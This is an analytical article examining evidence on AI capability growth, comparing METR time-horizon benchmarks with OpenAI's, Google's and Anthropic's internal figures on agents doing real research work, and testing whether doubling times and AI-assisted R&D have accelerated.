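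According to METR's website, agents did worse on messier tasks in its original study, and in later work their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring. METR also found that time horizons differ between fields, and expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A 40-hour horizon on software tasks therefore isn't evidence that an agent can do a week of research planning or management.

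These tests don't prove that there is a fixed limit, since they cover only a few kinds of work and Opus 5.5 did better than the models of a year earlier. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who will join the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised by the models' weak results on open-ended tasks, but said much more work was needed. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on tasks of this kind will remain hard to establish. Moving from "clearly below" a bar to "borderline above" it is an improvement, but the grades have no unit, so they can't show whether judgment is improving as fast as the length of software task that models can complete.

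## Success on real research work inside AI companies

METR's researchers choose the tasks they give to models and write clear instructions for them. OpenAI has instead studied what its own staff ask coding agents to do during ordinary research. Its two sets of results, published on 6 September and 18 November 2026, are hard to reconcile with METR's. Press reports put GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a human work week, yet OpenAI's agents finish fewer than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own.

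### How OpenAI scores its researchers' requests

For the September release, OpenAI analysed requests from January to July with an "agentic classifier", an AI system that examines the records of real sessions. It grouped the tasks by how long a human would need, which was estimated without timing anyone on the same work. It counted successes only among tasks whose true outcome it could determine, and left out any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. A "researcher" in its figures is anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

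Leaving out uncertain outcomes can change the success rate a lot. If the classifier can label only 60 of 100 tasks and marks 30 of those as successes, the published rate is 50%. The true rate could be anywhere from 30%, if the other 40 tasks all failed, to 70%, if they all succeeded. The labeled tasks probably also differ from the rest, because it is easier to tell whether a script ran than whether a research plan was good.

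Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the September release involved at least one intervention, a term OpenAI didn't define. In the subscription bug fix, the programmer answered a single question about renewal dates. A strict definition would put that task in the same category as one in which a researcher had to correct the agent's whole approach five times.

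The headline figures in November count only tasks that agents completed on their own, a stricter standard. If agents finish 40 of 100 long tasks and a researcher steps in on 22 of those 40, the success rate is 40% but the autonomous success rate is 18%. OpenAI also changed its method between the two releases, so the two sets of figures don't form a single series.

### Success from March to October

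Estimated autonomous success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks, as OpenAI reported in November. The average hides large differences between kinds of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* give several of OpenAI's rates that its own summary leaves out:

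| Kind of work | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve trained models | 25% |

The rates for communication, analysis and research infrastructure are for broad categories between August and October, and the others are for narrower kinds of task. The last row is surprising because agents failed three times in four on code that serves a model, even though they should get plenty of feedback from testing whether the code works and measuring its speed. Automatic checks therefore aren't enough to make real work easy for an agent. The task may also require knowledge of a large private codebase or unusual hardware.

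These differences matter for the trend because the mix of tasks changed. Suppose a team uses agents only to monitor training runs, where they always succeed 79% of the time, and to write serving code, where they always succeed 25% of the time. If monitoring grows from a tenth of the team's requests to half, its overall success rate rises from 30% to 52% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI describes a shift of this kind in its September release. Technical help and run monitoring, both of which agents do well, were among the uses that grew most between January and August.

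But researchers also delegated more high-level and longer tasks over time, according to the same release. If they now delegate harder tasks within each time band, the published rates understate the improvement. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that OpenAI warned that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the gain. OpenAI could separate the effect of these changes from improvements in the models by giving its October models a fixed sample of requests from March.

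The classifier may also count some poor work as success. According to TechRadar, researchers told OpenAI that tasks that look finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of human effort to correct. The classifier could miss such mistakes if they surface only after the session ends.

In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim can be true even if agents succeed on only 35% of tasks of less than a day, because an agent can complete some three-day tasks without doing so reliably.

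### Agent-workdays

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Jungco (2026) calculates in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that this equals 24.8 hours of agent running time for every eight hours of human work. Before June, the agents' total was below the humans'.

The total includes parallel agents and the sub-agents they start. If a researcher gives one problem to three agents for eight hours each and keeps the best answer, the total rises by three agent-workdays, but the researcher has one solution. The count would be the same if all three agents failed. It would fall if OpenAI switched to a model that did the same work in half the time, even though the researcher would be better off. Jungco therefore warns against reading 3.1 agent-workdays as the output of three extra researchers.

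The October figure of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher is per calendar day, while the mid-August figure of 3.1 is per working day. If researchers work five days a week, the October figure is equivalent to about eight per working day. Growth since mid-August would then be about 2.6-fold, rather than the 1.8-fold obtained by dividing 5.7 by 3.1.

OpenAI has some evidence that the extra running time is useful. Active experimenters ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI's computing power had also grown. Researchers posted less in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and one team stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments. But speeding up one stage of a project can save no more than the time that stage takes. If coding takes half of a project's time and agents cut that to nothing, the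 project takes half as long, however many agent-workdays the coding required. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

The researchers value the agents. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 people in an internal poll preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. In a separate survey, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power to keep frontier coding agents for three months. When another question asked about staff, the median answer was 40%. The trades were hypothetical, and the respondents work for the company that sells the agents.

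They were less impressed by the agents' ideas. Pretraining researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited it with key insights, and another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed all the ideas they named to people. These accounts agree with METR's finding that models are weaker at judgment than at coding, but they rely on the memories of people who might underrate a tool's contribution or overrate their own.

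### Google's chart and Anthropic's index

Google's figures come from *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), the 30 September announcement of its new frontier model. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam describes a chart in the release as very similar to OpenAI's, but for only one period. A single period can't show growth, or whether the tasks were typical, since Google staff might delegate different work in another month. Google also published the chart while promoting a product, so it had a reason to choose a favourable period.

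Anthropic's main figure, from a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, is an estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. Humans supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the estimate.

The share could rise because Claude leads harder projects, or because Anthropic now starts many small projects that Claude can handle and that nobody would have bothered with before. It also can't be converted into a time horizon, because leading a piece of work is different from completing it at a known success rate. If the models that make the ratings overrate work like their own, a rising share could partly reflect that bias. Naam criticises Anthropic for releasing less detailed data than OpenAI, and for making METR redact the most compelling evidence from its assessment of the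 company's progress.

### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

In his November essay, written after OpenAI's second release, Naam argues that forecasters have mistaken performance on benchmarks for performance at work. Two months earlier, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), he was sceptical of recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

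Naam looked for the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. It was about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the agents' tools, so the two companies' results aren't directly comparable.

He estimated benchmark horizons with a rule of thumb that links a model's score on Epoch's capability index to its 80% horizon on METR's tasks. These estimates were 33 times the real-work figure at OpenAI and 41 times the figure at Google, which implies benchmark horizons of nearly nine hours for OpenAI and about six hours for Google. By the same standard, the original AI 2027 scenario, a 2025 forecast of very fast progress, was more than 100 times too high.

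Naam also argues that the gap is widening. He writes that from June to October, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than either AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend predicted. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, the writer Richard Hanania later used Naam's chart to answer a critic who cited METR's results and other exponential trends as evidence that very capable AI is close.

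OpenAI's two headline rates allow a rough check. The middle of the two-to-four-hour band, on a logarithmic scale, is 2 hours 50 minutes, and the middle of the next band is 5 hours 39 minutes. METR's type of curve passes through the October rates of 46% and 35% at those lengths if

h = 133 minutes and β = 0.66,

where h is again the 50% horizon and β the steepness. The 80% horizon is then 133 × (1/4)^(1/0.66), or about 16 minutes. The match with Naam's figure is partly luck, since he adjusted his upwards and this calculation extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those in either band. But it shows that a success rate of 46% on tasks of about three hours is compatible with an 80% horizon of only a quarter of an hour.

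### Why real work gives a shorter horizon

Some of the 33-fold gap comes from the benchmark estimate of nearly nine hours, which extends a relationship among older models to newer ones. METR's chart gave Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours. The real-work figures are 15 times shorter than that at OpenAI and 27 times shorter at Google, though this comparison is also flawed because Mythos Preview comes from a third company. A modest error in the rule of thumb still could not explain the gap. The rule equates five index points with one doubling, so a factor of 33 would need an error of about 25 points.

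The definition of human time could account for much more of Naam's gaps. METR's contractors start a task with little background, and Naam accepts that an expert might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's classifier estimates the time a researcher would need in a codebase they already know, a task it rates at 16 minutes could take one of METR's contractors more than two and a half hours. A tenfold correction would reduce the gaps to about 3.3 at OpenAI and 4.1 at Google. OpenAI describes its measure only as the time "a human" would take, so the right correction could be anywhere from none to tenfold.

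Researchers also give agents unclear or impossible requests, which METR tries to exclude from its suite. These requests affect measured horizons most at high success rates. If one request in five is impossible, even a perfect agent can't exceed 80%, so its 80% horizon would look close to zero. Under that assumption, dividing both October rates by 0.8 raises the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to about 44, and the 50% horizon from a little over two hours to about four.

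That correction alone would leave the benchmark estimate 12 times higher. Combined with a tenfold correction for expertise, it would nearly close the gap at OpenAI, but only because both assumptions are generous. Naam had already allowed for impossible requests in his 16-minute figure, so the same correction shouldn't be applied to it again.

Real tasks differ from METR's in other ways too. *Against the METR graph*, Witkin's critique of the benchmark, lists several that METR had acknowledged. Scripts score every METR task, no task involves dealing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. Research at OpenAI often has all of these complications. An agent that launches a training run with the wrong settings can waste expensive computing time, and it may have to share the machines with other people's experiments.

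Lee adds that workplace tasks are often connected to one another and their goals can change while people work on them. A researcher who asks an agent to "rerun last week's comparison" may have agreed with a colleague at lunch to drop one of the models, which neither the agent nor a human newcomer would know.

Whether such failures count against the agent depends on the claim. For a claim about capability, it's reasonable to exclude requests that no one could have completed and to repair broken tools before judging the model. For a claim about autonomy in use, the failures matter because the researcher still has to come back and sort out the problem. Naam's data show that a nine-hour benchmark horizon doesn't mean an agent can be left alone with nine hours of ordinary research. They are weaker evidence that METR overstates what the models can do on the tasks it tests.

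If an agent fails because it lacks meeting notes or its search tool is faulty, the company can fix the problem without a better model. Success on real work could then rise quickly for reasons that no benchmark measures.

### Growth depends on the success rate

Naam's claim of slow growth seems to conflict with OpenAI's report that autonomous success doubled on two-to-four-hour tasks and rose 2.7-fold on four-to-eight-hour tasks in seven months. Applying the same calculation to the March rates shows how both can be true:

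| | March | October | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% | 2.0-fold |
| Success on 4–8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% | 2.7-fold |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 2.6-fold |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 1.3-fold |

Between March and October, the curve of success rate against task length became flatter. Agents completed many more long tasks, but the length of task they could complete reliably hardly changed. The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon would have taken more than a year and a half to double. Agents therefore became much more useful to people who want them to attempt a large job and will check the result, but only slightly more useful to people who need four successes in five.

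The 80% horizon in the bottom row is much less certain than the 50% horizon above it, because neither band contains tasks anywhere near as short as 16 minutes. If the October rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes, almost double the March value, while the 50% horizon would have changed by only five minutes. Naam's estimate of the 80% horizon should be better because he could use OpenAI's fuller monthly data, but it depends on how many requests he treats as impossible.

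Impossible requests alone could cause much of this flattening. As agents improve, they fail less often at feasible tasks, so more of their remaining failures on short tasks come from requests that no agent could complete. The measured 80% horizon would then grow slowly even if the models were improving quickly. Assuming a fixed share of impossible requests corrects for this only if that share is accurate and stays the same as researchers change what they delegate.

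Naam's choice of months also matters because OpenAI repeatedly restricted what its most capable models could do inside the company between June and October: after the July security incident, in August after early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and again in late September. Researchers may have had to use weaker models for some of their work, which would have slowed the growth of the 80% horizon regardless of what the newest models could do. OpenAI could test this by publishing each model's success rates and the kinds of task researchers gave it.

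## Whether growth is faster than the earlier trend

Since 2024, the length of software task that models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every three to four months, compared with about seven months over 2019–2025 as a whole. The evidence for that change is fairly good. The evidence that growth sped up again in 2026 is weaker. METR's results for public models seem to continue the pace of 2024 and 2025, but its study of Anthropic's internal data suggests that the company now improves its models almost twice as fast as before.

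### Published doubling times

In January 2026 METR calculated doubling times for three periods, using both its first suite of tasks (TH1) and the larger TH1.1. Three other organisations have since published estimates close to four months: the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026); the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026); and Anthropic in *When AI builds itself* (2026). Brackets in the table show METR's confidence intervals, where it gives them.

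| Estimate | Data | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR, TH1 and TH1.1 | 2019–2025 | 196 days (162–223) |
| METR, TH1 | Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) |
| METR, TH1.1 | Since 2023 | 131 days (107–161) |
| METR, TH1 | Since 2024 | 109 days |
| METR, TH1.1 | Since 2024 | 89 days |
| AI Futures Project | Published April 2026 | 4–4.5 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | METR's 80% horizons, published May 2026 | 4.2 months |
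| Anthropic | Published June 2026 | About 4 months |
| METR | Published November 2026 | 3.6 months, or about 110 days |

Another published estimate of the doubling time for 2019–2025 is 207 days, well inside METR's interval. METR's original chart, from March 2025, showed a doubling time of seven months, not the four that Newsroom America attributes to it. Four months is close to METR's later estimate for models since 2023.

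On TH1, the interval for models since 2023 overlaps widely with the interval for the whole period, so a single seven-month trend was still plausible. On TH1.1, the interval since 2023 ends at 161 days, and the whole-period interval starts at 162. This supports a real change of pace, but the comparison is rough because the two periods share many models. METR gives no intervals for the period since 2024, which has the fewest models and the fastest growth.

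### Window, tasks and models

The start date matters because progress was slow in 2023. On TH1.1, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and the November version 3.6. Claude Opus 4.5, released two years later, has a horizon of 320 minutes. The horizon doubled every 151 days on average from the March version to Opus 4.5, and every 116 days from the November version. Moving the start eight months later makes growth look 30% faster, although the starting horizon is almost the same. A trend measured from 2024 excludes most of the slow period but includes the recovery that followed.

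Changing the tasks can have a similar effect. GPT-4 and GPT-5 came out 877 days apart. On TH1 their horizons are 5.4 and 138 minutes, which means a doubling every 188 days. On TH1.1 they are 3.5 and 214 minutes, or a doubling every 148 days.

METR's doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days partly because METR didn't retest the oldest models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but combined their TH1 values with the new ones. The points then fit a straight line slightly less well than before. A bend in the trend would have this effect, but a mismatch between the two task suites could too.

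The correction of March 2026, by contrast, makes growth look slower, because it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut removes about a third of a doubling. Models gained roughly six doublings between early 2024 and the end of 2025, so a cut of that size would lengthen the 89-day doubling time by about 5%.

The choice of models matters most over short periods. The table gives the growth from one model to the next on TH1.1:

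| From | To | Days between releases | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 | 51 | 50 days |
| o3 | GPT-5 | 113 | 137 days |
| GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 188 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 73 | 62 days |

The third row, based on the TH1.1 horizons METR published in January 2026, could suggest that growth had returned to the seven-month trend, but on TH1 the same two models give a doubling time of 102 days. In February, the fourth row seemed to show very fast growth. Akimov, in *AGI Progress Journal*, calculated a doubling time of 49 days from GPT-5.2 to Opus 4.6 and inferred that Anthropic had made a specific breakthrough. But by his own fit, Opus 4.6 was only 1.43 standard deviations above the trend, which he also called normal variation. He used a horizon of 870 minutes for Opus 4.6, and METR's current figure is 719.

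Lee concluded in April that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be a statistical artefact. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.5 scored 320 minutes (about 5.3 hours), so the lower end would mean no growth and the upper end would mean a doubling every 20 days.

### Testing for a bend

A better test fits all the models at once and compares a straight line on the logarithmic chart with a line that bends. The bent line is

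log₂ H = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − T),

where H is the horizon, t is the release date in days and T is the date of the bend. The last term is zero until T and then counts the days since. The doubling time is 1/b before the bend and 1/(b + c) after it, so a single exponential has c = 0. A change from 196 days to 89 would need c to be about 0.006 doublings per day.

An analyst who tries many values of T and keeps the best one will find some bend even in steady growth with random scatter. To allow for this, the analyst can simulate steady growth many times with the same scatter, find the best bend in each simulation, and count how often it is as large as the observed one. The errors for different models are also correlated, because METR tests them on the same tasks. An unusual set of tasks can change the slope of the whole line, as the change of suite did. The analyst should therefore resample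 the tasks and repeat the entire fit, including the search for T.

The number of models needed to detect a change in growth rate depends on how much their horizons scatter around the trend. Opus 4.6's horizon was 1.95 times what Akimov's fit predicted, or 1.43 standard deviations above it, so one standard deviation is a factor of about 1.6. With that much scatter, five models spread evenly over 300 days would give the growth rate with a standard error of 0.0028 doublings per day. The difference between doubling times of 196 and 89 days is about two standard errors, so it would be barely detectable. A further halving from 89 days to 45 would be easy to detect, at four standard errors, but the difference between 89 and 110 days is less than one.

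Five reliable horizons from 2026 could therefore be enough to detect a doubling of the pace, but METR's results for the year don't provide five. They include an estimate for Opus 4.6, a minimum for Claude Mythos Preview, a range from 11 to more than 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, and a figure for GPT-6 Astra from a new suite.

### From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

A projection from GPT-5 gives a rough check. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and began to release Astra 392 days later. Starting at 214 minutes, the projected horizon is

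H = 214 × 2^(392/d) minutes,

where d is the doubling time in days.

| Doubling time | Projected horizon, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| 207 days | 13 hours |
| 196 days | 14 hours |
| 131 days | 28 hours |
| 89 days | 75 hours |

If Astra's reported work week means 40 hours, its horizon is almost three times what the seven-month trend predicts but about half what the 89-day trend predicts. The implied doubling time is 112 days, close to METR's 3.6 months.

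This calculation uses two uncertain horizons measured on different task suites, GPT-5's on TH1.1 and Astra's on METR's newer TH2. GPT-5's interval runs from 117 to 480 minutes, and switching from TH1 to TH1.1 raised its horizon by 55%. If switching to TH2 raised Astra's horizon by the same percentage, its 40 hours would be about 26 hours on the older tasks.

| Assumption | Implied doubling time |
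|---|---|
| GPT-5 at 214 minutes, Astra at 40 hours | 112 days |
| GPT-5 at 117 minutes | 90 days |
| GPT-5 at 480 minutes | 169 days |
| Astra at 26 hours | 137 days |
| GPT-5 at 480 minutes and Astra at 26 hours | 232 days |

Growth falls back to the seven-month trend only if two unfavourable assumptions both hold. Claude Mythos Preview supports the faster pace when compared with GPT-5 on the same task suite, TH1.1. Its horizon was at least 16 hours about eight months after GPT-5, when the seven-month trend would have given a little over eight hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on this suite, but the model's horizon would have to be far below 16 hours to fit the older trend.

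None of the rows shows a doubling time shorter than 89 days, so these figures don't support a second acceleration in 2026. But they can't rule out one that began in the summer, because a single year-long interval averages over any changes within it. Newsroom America's summary of METR's November update describes some abilities as still growing exponentially, which also suggests that the earlier trend continued.

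### Epoch's index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale, so it depends less on one set of programming tasks. A steady rise on this scale corresponds to steady exponential growth in time horizons. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score rose by around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. With data up to September 2026, Epoch put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

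As a rule of thumb, five points on the index equal one doubling of the 80% horizon, so the index can be compared with METR's results. Fifteen points a year is three doublings, or one every four months. The earlier pace, about eight points a year, would be one doubling every seven and a half months. The index therefore sped up by nearly the same amount as METR's results, at about the same time. The two findings aren't fully independent, because the rule comes from comparing the index with METR's horizons, but the date and size of the speed-up come from the index alone.

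Epoch scored GPT-5 at 150 and Astra at 167, a gain of 17 points in 392 days, or about 16 a year. This is slightly above the rate since 2024, but the choice of models could easily account for the difference. By the same rule, 17 points equals 3.4 doublings. If the 50% horizon grew at the same rate as the 80% horizon, Astra's 50% horizon would be about 38 hours, very close to the reported work week.

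If progress across the whole frontier had become 1.9 times as fast in October 2025, the best score would have risen by almost 29 points over the same period. Any acceleration that large must therefore be limited to some companies, to unreleased models, or to abilities that Epoch's index measures poorly.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the main evidence for such an acceleration. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. Anthropic let them examine scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staff numbers, internal surveys and about 15 interviews, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, which quotes the assessment at length.

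The researchers publicly relied on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 times is wider because it also covers doubts about whether the index is a good measure.

METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, though Infobae notes that METR considers this number very uncertain. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) gives the same share. With that share and the 1.9-fold estimate, AI help would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without it the company would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR also thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the faster growth began.

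The answer depends heavily on whether the analysis includes unreleased models. thezvi acknowledges that, with public models alone, one can argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single step up and the pace is otherwise unchanged. Anthropic's technical report on Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of about 1.7, and newer internal models raised the estimate to 1.9.

A one-time jump can look like faster growth for a year. Suppose an index normally rises 15 points a year and one exceptional model adds ten more. That year's gain is 25 points, or 1.7 times the usual rate. The next year's gain would return to 15 if the exceptional model was a one-off, but would stay at 25 if growth had lastingly accelerated. The newer internal models make the one-off explanation less likely because they continue the rise after the jump.

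Including them is also fair only if METR dated all the models in the same way. Suppose a company's models improve steadily and it releases each one three months after finishing it. If an analyst dated the old models by release and the newest by completion, 15 months of progress would appear to have taken 12, overstating the pace by 25%. Even an error of this size would explain little more than a quarter of a 90% increase.

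Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, but many of the redacted results had several plausible interpretations. The redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration.

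Mother Jones reports that critics question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a commercial interest in appearing to progress quickly. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. Access to the underlying scores gives METR's estimate more weight than a company's announcement. The 80% attribution deserves less weight than the 1.9-fold increase, because readers can't see the calculation or most of the data behind it.

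### Catching up, spending and easily checked tasks

Anthropic's faster progress could partly be catching up. If a rival's models gain 15 points in a year, and Anthropic starts ten points behind and draws level, Anthropic gains 25 points while the best score from any company rises by 15. However, METR's older results suggest that the gap was small. On TH1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 122 minutes in September 2025, compared with 138 for GPT-5, a difference of less than a fifth of a doubling, or about one index point. Anthropic may have been further behind in other fields, but catching up can't explain gains that took it past its rivals.

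Combining companies' figures can also create an apparent acceleration, as happens with revenue. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold.

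Suppose one of two companies has 90% of their combined revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while the other has 10% and grows tenfold. Combined revenue rises 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. Its growth rate rises although neither company's does, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year. Revenue growth is therefore poor evidence that the models are improving faster, and it also depends on prices and marketing.

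The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano have pointed to rising spending as another explanation. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration, but a company can also spend more on experiments, data and staff. METR examined figures on several of these, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

Spending and AI help aren't entirely separate causes either. A company that runs ten times as many agents has to pay for the chips they use, so if those agents speed up research, the larger budget and the AI help both contributed. To separate the two, METR would need to estimate how much progress Anthropic would have made by spending the same money on people and ordinary experiments.

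METR cautions that AECI consists of tasks whose results are easy to check, so the index may exaggerate improvement in more useful work. OpenAI's success rates on its researchers' requests give some idea of the difference. They imply a 50% horizon that doubled about every five months between March and October 2026. There is no comparable record from before 2026, so these data can't show whether progress on real research work has accelerated. Naam argues that real work lags behind benchmarks, but that is a different comparison from METR's, which is between Anthropic's benchmark scores and the company's earlier ones.

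### Why growth became faster

The first speed-up coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers trained with much more reinforcement learning. Such an increase can add little to the total computing power used in training at first. If a developer uses 100 units of computing power on pretraining and one unit on reinforcement learning, two tenfold increases in reinforcement learning bring it to 100 units and only roughly double the total, from 101 to 200. A third tenfold increase brings reinforcement learning to 1,000 units and the total to 1,100, which is 5.5 times as much.

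If this was the main cause, growth should slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the budget, perhaps returning to a doubling every seven months. The GPT-5 projection suggests that growth had not slowed that much by September 2026. Astra's result would fit the seven-month trend only if the new suite inflated its horizon by a factor of 2.8. A partial slowdown, with the doubling time rising from 89 days to about 110, would fit the explanation, but that change is too small to distinguish from noise.

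OpenAI has released data relevant to this explanation on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gives the correct next token an average probability of one in eight (using the geometric mean) has a perplexity of 8. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, reports little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart. It reports that pretraining then improved from GPT-5.3 onwards, with a large gain by GPT-6.2 and a further one in the next internal model.

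This pattern suggests that progress at OpenAI up to late 2025 came mostly from reinforcement learning and other later stages of training, as the one-off explanation requires. It also suggests that OpenAI found a second source of improvement just as the first might have been running out. Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact. OpenAI accepts that it used little test text, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o it changed how its models divide text into tokens, which can change the scores.

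Astra's results without written reasoning are consistent with a gain from pretraining. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates the model's 50% horizon at between eight minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes, when it must answer without writing out intermediate steps (a chain of thought, or CoT). An earlier forecast, based on models from 2019 to April 2026, was that such horizons would pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Even the low estimate of eight minutes puts Astra more than a year ahead of that forecast.

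This is the clearest departure from a trend among public models in 2026. The estimate is imprecise because it comes from a single model that solved nearly all the tasks. The model also had to answer each problem in one go, whereas an agent can reason and use tools over many steps, so a large gain on this test may add much less to what an agent can finish.

If AI assistance is now the main cause, growth should keep accelerating as the assistants improve. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much help that would take. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. She treats progress as the product of training compute and better methods, so their growth rates add up. If each supplies half of the normal growth and compute keeps its old pace, doubling the total requires methods to improve three times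 as fast:

0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

If methods supply two thirds of the growth, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it. She assumes that researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better methods, so progress in methods rises with the square root of the amount of work. Research labour then has to speed up four to nine times, the square of that range. She arrives at about ten times because new methods also get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

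Anthropic staff gave a similar answer in informal Slack polls, estimating that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and an individual's speed-up doesn't carry over to the whole company. Cotra's result is also sensitive to its inputs. If the acceleration was 1.3-fold, the bottom of METR's range, and AI caused 80% of it, methods would have to improve about 1.5 times as fast under the same equation. Labour would then have to be only about 2.2 times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

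A tenfold speed-up doesn't necessarily mean that agents work alone. People at Anthropic told METR that AI mainly assists researchers and seldom contributes independently, although there were signs that this would soon change. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had revised its view of the bottlenecks several times and wasn't confident in this conclusion. Cotra's naive extrapolation, in which better models keep speeding up the research that improves them, reaches superintelligence within a year. That requires the feedback to stay strong even as experiments, chips and good ideas increasingly limit a faster workforce.

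| Main cause | Expected doubling time | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| One-off growth in reinforcement learning | Lengthens towards seven months | Each further increase in training buys less |
| Better pretraining | Stays near four months while the gains last | Perplexity keeps falling |
| AI-assisted research | Keeps getting shorter | Progress slows when researchers lose access to the best models |

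OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were too short to serve as the test in the last row. A company would have to withhold its best models from some research teams for months, keep their budgets the same and compare their progress with other teams' progress.

It will take longer to tell from task lengths alone whether the doubling time is shrinking. Suppose the horizon starts at 40 hours and the next doubling takes 110 days. If the doubling time stays constant, the horizon reaches about 400 hours after a year. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it reaches about 570 hours. These differ by a factor of 1.4, which is smaller than the scatter of 1.6 in Akimov's fit, so one model released at the end of that year would not be enough to tell the two apart. After two years they would differ by a factor of about 13.
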